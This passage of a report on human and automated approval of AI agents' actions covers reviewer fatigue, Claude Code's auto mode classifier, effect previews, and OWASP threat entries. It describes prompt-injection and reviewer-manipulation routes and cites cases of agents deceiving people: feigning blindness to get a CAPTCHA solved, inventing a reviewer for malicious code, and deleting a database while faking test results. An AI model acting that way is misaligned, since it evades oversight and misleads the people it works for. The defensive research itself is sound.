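Turan's capacity model shows how asking for approval less often could reduce fatigue, but Yan's experiment found no benefit. Participants who saw only escalated actions approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than those who had to approve everything. The difference could be chance, and sessions of about 11 minutes left little time for fatigue to develop, so fewer requests might still help over a working day.

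Designers of a safeguard also have to choose which requests can skip the check. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because Anthropic expects programmers to review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Skipping the check makes sense for reversible actions because a mistake does less harm, but someone still has to notice the mistake before they can undo it.

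Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread a long job over several people. The best evidence for breaks comes from studies of prolonged watching, where half an hour's rest fully restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. But a programmer who works alone has nobody to hand over to, and breaks don't make harmful requests any less rare.

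Planted test requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, address the problem that reviewers rarely see bad requests. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

The formula for the best criterion gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and handles 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. They should catch about 5 of the 10. If the organisation adds 42 harmful test requests, 5% of all requests will be harmful, and a reviewer who adjusts fully to that rate should catch about 7 of the 10 real ones. They would also make 42 more decisions and raise about five more false alarms. This estimate assumes that reviewers can't tell the tests from real requests. If the tests were crude, reviewers would only learn to spot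 tests.

An organisation can run such tests safely by changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers. It could then give reviewers who miss a test a break or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may start trying to meet the measure instead of reviewing carefully. For example, a reviewer could satisfy a minimum reading time by leaving the prompt open.

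### Running the command before asking

Even a well-rested reviewer can't tell from the words `make migrate` whether the command will update a database or wipe part of it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each command before asking for approval.

Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment. It then runs the agent's command there with the network off and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

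In one test, the report on `make migrate` showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, because the command also deleted three tables. The model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

The main experiment used 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command ran. An approver who reads only the request and the command therefore has a d′ of 0.

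| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When no approval was required, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Without a report, the model prevented most of that harm but also blocked most of the harmless commands. Predictions reduced the harm further but didn't help the model recognise harmless commands, so it was the observed effects that let it distinguish them from dangerous ones.

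Wu and colleagues also put Caper into Claude Code in place of the auto mode classifier, and harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both versions ran on an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure how well Anthropic's own classifier would do. On a second set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the agent completed fewer tasks safely (48.6%, down from 57.4%) and more often declined or stopped to ask. Caper added about half a second of computing for each allowed command.

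The approver in all these tests was a language model. The report might also help people, since it is typically under a kilobyte, about the length of a paragraph, while the raw record runs to more than 60 kilobytes. With a weaker model as the approver, however, the report cut the share of harmless twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have led the weaker model to approve actions it should have blocked, and a tired person might misread it in the same way.

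A preview shows only what happens inside the sandbox. It can't recall a sent email, and code that runs safely once may do damage the next time. For a bank transfer or a message to a customer, the reviewer needs a separate source that an attacker can't also alter, such as a hardware wallet's screen or a phone call to the supplier.

### Judging before reading the advice

Previews help by giving reviewers more information, but withholding some at first may help against automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it can't become their starting point. Auditors can also check this record later. Other designs let reviewers choose whether to see the recommendation, or prompt them at high-stakes moments to say what evidence would change their mind.

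Medical experiments only partly support this. In Xu's study, physicians resisted wrong advice better when they had formed their own view first. The physicians in Chanda's study also formed their own view first, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

A reviewer has to see an action to judge it, so a workable version for approval gates would hide only the agent's explanation at first. The programmer would see the command, say what they expect it to change, and only then see the explanation. If this took 20 seconds per request, 100 requests a day would take about 33 minutes, which is too long for all but the riskier actions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

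Anthropic applies a stricter version to its classifier, which never receives the agent's own messages. If it did, it might accept an argument that the user had already implicitly approved an action. When Anthropic included those messages and the output of the agent's tools in a test, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. The experiments on persuasive explanations make it plausible that human reviewers would also do better without the agent's account, at least at first.

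### Rules that hold under pressure

Call-backs and delays help a reviewer resist pressure because they leave less to decide. The clerk can tell the finance director that the rule applies to everyone. A fixed delay removes the advantage of an urgent deadline and gives other people time to object, as Demir did when an agent submitted malicious code to myNetwork.

Both rules make honest requesters wait. Some honest requests are urgent, so organisations allow exceptions, and a social engineer will then ask for one. By contrast, Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

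Separation of duties means the person who wants something done can't also approve it. Programmers who use coding agents normally break this rule, because the programmer who asks for a bug fix also approves the agent's commands. Every refusal then delays their own work. Separating the roles would take a second programmer.

Adding a second reviewer can also make the first one less careful. People often make less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. Suppose two reviewers would each miss 10% of harmful requests when working alone. If each relies on the other and starts to miss 32%, together they miss about 10%, so the organisation pays two people for the protection it had with one. Searching in pairs also failed to raise detection in Wolfe's experiments with rare targets. A second reviewer should help more if the two answer separately and use different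 sources of information.

A second automated reviewer doesn't become less thorough, but it can reject too many requests. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, had language models judge 1,215 access requests. The best model wrongly approved one and wrongly rejected ten. Requiring a second model's approval as well prevented the wrong approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed. With Turan's weights of 50 for a wrong approval and 1 for a wrong rejection, the weighted error total rose from 60 to 181.

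Training reviewers to recognise manipulation is cheaper, but it seems to protect them only weakly. Large workplace trials of anti-phishing training have tended to find small benefits. In the survey of 203 developers, those who knew about security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Most of these protections take people's time, which is a major reason to let software answer routine requests. Auto mode does this in two stages. The first quickly approves or blocks each request and leans towards blocking. If it blocks a request, the second reasons more carefully about the same information and can overrule the block.

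In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier's first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The second stage made the classifier better at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones (d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6), but also shifted it toward approving actions (c rose from about −0.1 to 0.8). If misses and false blocks are weighted as Turan weights them, adding the second stage is worthwhile unless more than about 1.5% of actions are harmful. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

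A false block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a second set it had withheld. Anthropic reports that on the second set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

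The figures are consistent, since half of 12% plus 2% of the remaining 88% is just under 8%. The second set is good evidence that the classifier hadn't simply learned the attacks Anthropic had seen, but it doesn't show how the classifier would do against attackers who adapt to the new version. Anthropic also cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in real use, because Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses.

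In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the test is little help in judging what the classifier adds. An automated reviewer made a clearer difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about such attacks.

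### What the classifier can't know

Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it facts it had lacked. For example, its input now includes whether a code repository is public or private, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

Evidence that the user gave permission is harder to supply. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

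*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target, scope or risk. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 37% of all the actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. But even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier blocked 30% of those it should have stopped and 32% of those it should have allowed, so it did about as well as chance at telling them apart (a d′ of about zero).

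Ji and colleagues chose these cases for their ambiguity and don't think they contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. They also tested auto mode in April, before the improvements Anthropic reported in August. Another person reading the same requests would also have had to guess what the user meant. When a request is ambiguous and the action is hard to undo, there is good reason to ask the user, who knows what they meant.

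Models can judge requests very accurately when someone has written down the permissions. Jing and colleagues tested eight automated reviewers on 160 cases, keeping an operation such as a refund the same and changing only the evidence of who had authorised it, for instance by revoking a delegation. Two reviewers judged every case correctly. The other six made errors or gave no usable answer in some cases, and one of them, a model built to detect harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests.

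The same experiments show why it isn't enough to count the harmful actions a reviewer stops. One small model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 cases only because it failed to answer in the required format. It let through just 10 of the 80 legitimate operations.

A classifier that reads only requests and commands also can't determine what hidden code will do. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to run a package that turns out to be malicious. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage whether a person or a classifier approves the action.

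Sometimes no reviewer is available. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), unattended runs that start a new session on Anthropic's cloud normally begin in auto mode. If the classifier blocks too many actions, a prompt stays pending until someone opens the session.

### Replacing the reviewer or redesigning the work

Anthropic argues for replacing most prompts with a classifier, partly because its testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. It also reports that 62% of users had avoided prompts by using bypass mode or telling Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Without a classifier, many of them would probably review few commands or none. Business customers who adopted auto mode also complete about 25% more code changes, although these early adopters may already have differed from other customers. In October, Anthropic said it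 would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on several plans.

Mitchell and colleagues blame poor reviewing on the way developers design agents. An agent produces more material than anyone can read, in a form that suits the software, for a person who is also trying to get their own work done. They draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare case when they are needed. They want developers to give the reviewer's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

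Auto mode could create this situation. When it goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, the user may not have followed the work for hours.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn to review agents' actions as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in a plan that is already running. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly.

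In practice the two sides agree on much. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks and clear limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The two sides disagree about how involved people should stay in the rest of the work, and that involvement may affect how well people review the high-stakes changes.

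In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier did better than testers who were given ordinary prompts, at least on clearly dangerous commands, but this doesn't show that it would beat reviewers who had previews of effects, fewer requests and regular tests. Mitchell and colleagues list protections without measuring their effects, and some of their evidence that AI use erodes skills comes from self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays. The classifier has much better evidence behind it for routine commands, but neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues have tested the arrangements they recommend for rare, high-stakes decisions.

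Because people can't approve every step of a long task, one compromise is to ask for their decision only at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Operators then remove some of these points as the agent proves reliable.

However, reliability is hard to prove when failures are rare. If an agent completes 300 actions without harm, its true rate of harmful actions could still plausibly be as high as 1%. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 harmless actions in a row. Even that record may not predict the agent's later behavior if its work changes or somebody gains influence over the agent. Jia Tan did apparently sound work for more than two years before adding the backdoor to XZ Utils.

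## Where security classifications put reviewer manipulation

Most teams start with a published list when deciding which threats to protect their reviewers from. If the list leaves out reviewer overload, or mentions it only under a heading about something else, a team may never test for it.

### What each kind of list is for

A threat taxonomy classifies the ways a system can fail or be attacked. Designers go through it and check whether each threat applies to their system. Some overlap between entries does little harm, because a designer who meets the same threat twice loses only a few minutes.

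A weakness list catalogues faults in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them. It gives each kind of fault a single name, so the people who find and fix a fault know they mean the same thing. The best-known example is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

A ranked top ten lists the risks its editors consider most serious, for readers who will never work through a full taxonomy. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits two such lists with turning scattered research into categories that security teams can test, but criticises their narrow scope and how little detail they give about how attacks appear in practice. Cisco had a reason to find fault because it was presenting its own framework, but any list of ten has to drop some threats and merge others.

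Each type of classification would treat the Bybit theft differently. A taxonomy might describe an attacker who falsifies what a reviewer sees. A weakness list would describe the fault that allowed this, a signing page that could change without the signers noticing. The editors of a top ten would have to decide whether such attacks are serious enough to displace another entry.

### Two entries in OWASP's threat list

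OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Version 1.1 of its threat list for AI agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), groups 17 numbered threats under six questions about the system. The fifth question, whether the system needs people in order to work, covers two threats, T10 and T15.

T10 is called Overwhelming Human in the Loop. A "human in the loop" is a person whose decision the system depends on, such as a reviewer. In the longer of its two definitions, attackers burden people with so many requests, or such complicated ones, that they rush their approvals. This definition also places the problem in systems with many agents, although a single coding agent can easily produce hundreds of approval prompts.

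The three scenarios under T10 cover more than a high volume of requests. In one, the attacker compromises the interface between the person and the system, invents a context for the decision and obscures critical information. This is false context, which would work even on a reviewer who gets one request a day. In another, the attacker floods the reviewer with requests and adds artificial time pressure. In the third, the attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies until people no longer trust the system.

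A reviewer who distrusts an agent might start rejecting everything, which stops useful work but doesn't let anything harmful through. The danger is greater if the reviewer stops trusting the warnings. For example, if a guard marks 20 requests a week in red and 10 of them are harmful, an attacker who triggers another 180 red marks on harmless requests cuts the harmful share from 50% to 5%. The reviewer may then reasonably stop paying attention to red marks. This attack both floods the reviewer and erodes trust, so it makes sense to put flooding and loss of trust under one entry.

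In T15, Human Manipulation, an attacker gains influence over an agent, which then misleads a person who trusts it too much. In OWASP's main example, a business assistant reads text planted by an attacker and gives the user the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, so the user pays the attacker. In another example, the assistant tells the user to click a link to a supposed security update.

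Neither example needs an approval gate. The person who clicks on the link isn't reviewing a proposed action, so T15 covers many victims who aren't reviewers. Where there is a gate, T15 overlaps with T10. If a clerk sees a false account number on an approval screen, T10 applies if the attacker altered the screen, and T15 applies if a compromised agent supplied the number. The clerk sees the same number in both cases, but the difference matters to whoever has to repair the system.

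Some deception by agents belongs elsewhere in the list. T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours, includes agents that, without any malicious input, deceive people to reach a goal. In one example, an agent persuaded a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. T16 includes an attack that bypasses human reviewers rather than manipulating them. A malicious agent manipulates the exchange between agents so that a sensitive action is approved automatically.

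OWASP recommends one set of protections for both T10 and T15, but at least one of them could undermine another. It suggests AI-written summaries to help reviewers decide faster. These might relieve overloaded reviewers, but they also give a compromised agent another way to mislead them.

The list also relies on human reviewers to defend against other threats. It recommends human confirmation of high-risk actions under T7, and manual review of code with elevated privileges under T11, which concerns malicious code. An attacker who succeeds with T10 therefore weakens the defences against T7 and T11 too. Both recommendations also increase the number of requests reviewers receive.

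### What happened to overload in the top ten

On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it describes as the most critical security risks facing agents. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, which is easy to confuse with the numbering of the longer list. For example, ASI10 (Rogue Agents) does not correspond to T10.

The entry closest to reviewer manipulation is ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. The launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes it as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides, gives a fuller definition, in which attackers exploit people's excessive trust through deception, emotional manipulation or "fake explainability" to obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals.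 (The slide is still marked as a release candidate, so the wording may predate the final version.)

ASI09 is closer to this subject than T15 in one way, because both descriptions of ASI09 mention approvals. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", but an attacker has influenced the verification by planting a false entry in the assistant's memory. The operator approves the payment, which is fraudulent.

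None of the ten titles mentions overload. Going by titles alone, T15 has an obvious successor in ASI09, but there is none for T10 or for T4, Resource Overload, the corresponding attack on computers. The editors may not have dropped either threat, though, since they had to fit 17 threats into ten entries.

Other writers have placed overload under ASI09. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises the entry as "human-agent trust exploitation and decision-fatigue attacks". *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to the agent software OpenClaw, puts both "consent fatigue" and missing confirmation under human-agent trust exploitation. Missing confirmation means that an agent deletes files or sends messages in bulk without asking anyone, so the category also covers actions that no one reviews.

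Suppose a reviewer receives 300 requests, all accurately described, and fatigue leads them to approve a harmful one without reading it. This is a clear case of T10. It doesn't meet Sotiropoulos's definition of ASI09, because nobody deceived the reviewer or played on their emotions. The reviewer may not trust the agent much either, and may only want the prompts to stop. Classifying the case as ASI09 would require stretching "trust" to cover someone who has stopped evaluating the requests.

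The omission from the titles probably doesn't mean that OWASP's contributors considered overload unimportant. Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work on the top ten, lists "Scaling Human Oversight" among four kinds of new risk that agents bring. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they released version 1.1 of the threat list to match the top ten, and it still has T10 and T15 as separate entries. A team that reads only the titles of the top ten won't see overload named, but it will find it in the longer threat list.

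ASI09 also has less evidence behind it than some other entries. The launch announcement names a real incident or demonstrated exploit for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak, an attack that made Microsoft's Copilot leak data through email. It names none for ASI09, and the supplier payment in the slides appears to be an invented example. The lack of real examples is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because successful ones are easy to miss.

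### Whether there has to be an attacker

Security classifications usually assume an attacker, but an honest mistake can also mislead a reviewer. People who apply OWASP's categories have handled such cases in different ways.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, assigns one or more of OWASP's ten codes to each of 451 records. It applies ASI09 when a person relies too heavily on "deceptive or incorrect" output and takes the consequential action. This covers incorrect output that no attacker caused. For example, the code applies if an agent wrongly reports that it has read every file and a manager releases the software because of that report. Sotiropoulos's definition would include this case only if somebody had caused the false report.

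The rule also requires the person to act. When an agent in AISI's test invented a second reviewer to vouch for its malicious code, the maintainer of myNetwork refused the change, so the attempt wouldn't count as ASI09. It would probably count as ASI10, which in the registry covers agents that behave deceptively outside their authorised scope. This is a sensible way to index harm, but it means the ASI09 records leave out people who refused, so nobody could use them to calculate how often such manipulation succeeds. The compilers present the codes as an index of mechanisms and warn against treating them as a measure of severity or real-world risk.

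*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) extends T15 in a similar direction. It applies OWASP's list to cars in which several agents plan the driving, and includes the case of an agent that unintentionally influences its passenger through framing, confidence or emphasis. One agent records the passenger's resulting feedback as a preference, and another uses it to plan the drive. The plan can then pass a later check because it matches what the passenger apparently asked for. This can happen without an attacker, although an attacker could also exploit it.

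OWASP's own documents classify the same incident differently, which shows how much room there is for interpretation. In 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. The threat list gives this as an example of a supply chain attack, a category for compromised outside components, while the launch announcement and the slides use it as their example of a rogue agent. The test results also gave false context to anyone relying on them, but none of these documents uses the case to illustrate the entries about human trust.

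Both classifications describe what went wrong with the agent, which engineers need to know. But a team searching such lists for ways reviewers can be misled would have to look under several headings that don't mention people.

### Classifications beyond OWASP

In a paper on "AI agent traps", Google DeepMind researchers classify manipulated websites, emails and other material that an agent may come across by what they target. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, the targets are the agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, networks of several agents, and the human behind the agent. In the last of these categories, human-in-the-loop traps, a compromised agent might wear down the user's attention, supply misleading summaries that sound technical, or exploit automation bias.

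This category gives fatigue and deception equal weight, unlike T15 and the short definitions of ASI09. It is also narrower than reviewer manipulation in general, because it covers only attacks that pass through the agent and so excludes, for example, an attacker who phones the reviewer directly.

Franklin, one of the paper's authors, wrote on X that every type of trap had documented proof-of-concept attacks. According to The Decoder, the paper calls the human-in-the-loop category largely unexplored. Both can be true if someone has shown such an attack is possible but hardly anyone has measured how well it works on real users.

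*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) treats interaction between people and agents as a security boundary, because instructions, authority and consequential decisions cross it. Trust can be exploited in both directions. Attackers may use social engineering to influence how users and agents exchange information and authority, and a compromised or merely misleading agent may win people over with persuasive explanations or assurances. The paper's taxonomy also includes the problems of weak or bypassed human oversight and agents with too much authority.

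*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, includes overload without an attacker. It mentions oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene as one of several ways a whole system of agents can malfunction. The framework focuses mainly on how agents affect each other rather than on how they interact with people.

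Who can fix the problem depends on who controls the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step, an organisation can apply fewer controls on its own. A company whose own agents flood its reviewers with requests can make those agents escalate less. If the requests come from other companies' agents, it can filter or refuse them, but it needs those companies' cooperation to reduce the number sent. Curl's maintainers were in much the same position with bug reports.

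Two older MITRE catalogues cover parts of the problem in software, whether or not it involves AI. One of them, ATT&CK, lists repeated login requests like those Uber's contractor received as Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation. That entry is about login approvals, so it wouldn't naturally cover a flood of payment requests or agent commands, even though the effect on the person could be the same.

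CWE-451, User Interface Misrepresentation of Critical Information, covers interfaces that obscure important information or let someone falsify it or its source. This fits the altered page that Bybit's signers saw. It could also cover a badly designed prompt that no attacker has touched, since a weakness exists before anyone exploits it. It would not cover a clear, accurate prompt that a tired person approves without reading.

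The table compares these entries and counts flooding under fatigue.

| Entry | What is attacked or fails | Attacker required? | Routes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop (OWASP) | The reviewer's capacity, the interface, trust in the system | Yes | Fatigue, false context, some time pressure |
| T15, Human Manipulation (OWASP) | A user's trust in an agent | Yes, but not in the study of vehicles | False context, social engineering through an agent |
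| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (Sotiropoulos) | A user's trust in an agent's output | Yes, but not in the incident registry | False context, social engineering through an agent; fatigue only in some readings |
| Human-in-the-loop traps (The Decoder) | The human behind the agent | Yes | Fatigue, false context |
| Trust manipulation (*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*) | Trust between users and agents | No, a misleading agent is enough | False context, social engineering |
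| Saturated oversight (Reid and colleagues) | People's capacity to intervene | No | Fatigue |
| Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation (ATT&CK) | The holder of an account | Yes | Fatigue, for logins only |
| CWE-451 | The interface | No | False context |

T10 comes closest to covering all three routes, although its name suggests only one. Its main gap is ordinary pressure from another person. Two accounts complained to Lasse Collin without overloading him with approval requests, altering his screen or working through an AI agent. That case falls outside the scope of a list of threats to agents. But someone could put the same pressure on a person who approves an agent's actions, and a team that works only from such a list might overlook it.

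The similarity between some of these entries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compilers borrow from each other. OWASP credits earlier work by the US standards institute NIST, academics and companies. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's work on how agents fail refers to OWASP's threat list, as do products from Microsoft and Amazon. Several lists may include an entry about human trust because one group thought of it and others found it reasonable.

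A threat may be missing from one list because its editors expected readers to find it in another. For general threats to AI systems, for example, OWASP refers readers to other documents, including ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* also warns that something left out of its mapping may still apply.

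### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act separates mistakes by the people overseeing a system from attacks on the system. Article 14 deals with human oversight and Article 15 with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Both apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on the system's output.

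Article 14 thus treats automation bias as something to expect in normal use, whether or not there is an attacker. However, the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that being aware of the bias may not protect people much.

The Article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. As with Bybit's three signatures, the extra check adds little if both people look at the same misleading screen.

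Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting the systems' vulnerabilities. As adopted in 2024, the Article lists attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It doesn't list attacks on the person overseeing the system.

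That list isn't exhaustive, so the general duty could still apply to some attacks on overseers. Suppose an official must approve the benefit decisions that an AI system recommends. If an outsider alters the official's approval screen, they have exploited a vulnerability and changed how the system is used, so Article 15 very probably applies. It is less clear whether the article covers flooding. An outsider who submits thousands of fake applications may be using the system as its designers intended, and it is debatable whether the system's failure to limit them is a vulnerability.

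Suppose the official receives a forged message that appears to come from a superior, demanding that a suspicious claim be approved before five o'clock. The message exploits no vulnerability in the AI system, so Article 15 probably doesn't cover it. Article 14's warning about automation bias doesn't fit either, because the official relied too heavily on a person, not on the system's output. Article 14 also requires that the official be able to overrule the system, but here the system may have been right to flag the claim, and the official gave in to pressure.

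## Does reviewer manipulation need a category of its own?

The forged message to the benefits official fits neither Article 14 nor Article 15, and the threat lists have similar gaps. A new category could fill them, but it would make the list longer for every user and add a boundary for analysts to dispute.

### Target, cause, remedy and owner

A new category is most useful if its attacks share a target that no other category lists, work the same way, need the same remedy and are the same person's job to prevent. Different analysts should also agree on which incidents belong in it.

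Reviewer manipulation has a distinct target, because overload, false context and pressure are all used to influence a person's answer at an approval gate. This distinguishes reviewers from other people an attacker might mislead, such as someone who clicks on a fake security update.

These attacks make reviewers fail for different reasons. Flooding wears down their attention, a forged screen gives them nothing suspicious to notice, and pressure makes it harder for them to refuse. A finding about one attack may not apply to the others.

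Most remedies are also specific to one route. Bybit's signers were approving a single transfer, so sending them fewer requests would not have helped, and a clearer hardware wallet would not have helped Lasse Collin. The remedies depend much less on whether there is an attacker. In Turan's simulations, the escalation setting that limits ordinary fatigue also makes a reviewer harder to flood. Classifying by remedy would therefore separate the routes but keep attacks and accidents together.

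Planted test requests are an exception, because an organisation can use them to check how a reviewer handles all three routes. Limiting what one approval can do also helps with all three, but it reduces the damage from many other attacks too, so it is a weak reason for a separate category.

It is often unclear who should prevent the manipulation. Safe ran the page that misled Bybit's signers, a hardware maker designed the display on the signing device, and Bybit decided how its staff should check transfers. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents involving AI agents, warns that spreading decisions across a model provider, an evaluator, an infrastructure operator and a human approver can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is clearly charged with preventing harm.

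The lack of an owner could also be a reason to create the category, since a named threat is easier to assign. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk in their framework, and describe the gap where no existing organisation can. A list of threats to reviewers could do the same.

### Whether analysts would agree

No published study seems to have asked several analysts to sort cases of reviewer manipulation. Studies of other security classifications often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of influences on the response to cyber incidents, describes as adjusting for chance:

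κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of incidents on which two analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of incidents and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.67.

Analysts can agree closely when the entries are short and technical. In *On Privacy Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2021), coders who sorted 41 software weaknesses and 157 vulnerabilities by privacy threat reached a kappa of about 0.87 on both sets. In *A Fly in the Ointment* (2022), a study of faults in Ethereum programs, the kappa between two experts rose from 0.60 to above 0.90. The two experts had devised the categories together, so analysts new to the scheme might agree less.

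Agreement was much lower where analysts had to judge consequences. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023), three pairs of analysts read reports of attacks and weaknesses in the software supply chain. They had trained until they agreed consistently, but their kappa for the impacts of each failure was only 0.34. Sorting cases of reviewer manipulation might be just as hard, because it can require guessing why somebody said yes. Uber's account, for example, doesn't make clear why its contractor said yes.

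The closest test of a classification for AI incidents is in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), where three of the designers of a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to tag five incidents. Their agreement index averaged 0.71, but five incidents are far too few to rely on. For two analysts who agree on 80% of incidents, as in the example above, the 95% margin of error on kappa would be roughly ±0.6 with five incidents and ±0.09 with 200.

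In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate entries for OWASP's list of risks in language-model applications. In human checks, the share of correct labels ranged from 93% for some entries to 13% for another. The models did worst where an entry's definition didn't clearly separate it from similar entries. When Lambros and Wilson tried the taxonomy on 46 incidents collected by OWASP's agent group, they reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

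These results measure how well models sort incidents, but Lambros and Wilson also found categories that people could not reliably tell apart. A political deepfake fits three entries because it is misleading content, an adversary's weapon and an attack through video. The entries overlap because the first describes the output, the second the purpose and the third the medium. Existing entries related to reviewers also overlap. A single false payment screen can involve both the interface fault described in CWE-451 and the misplaced trust in an agent described in T15.

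### The case for a category

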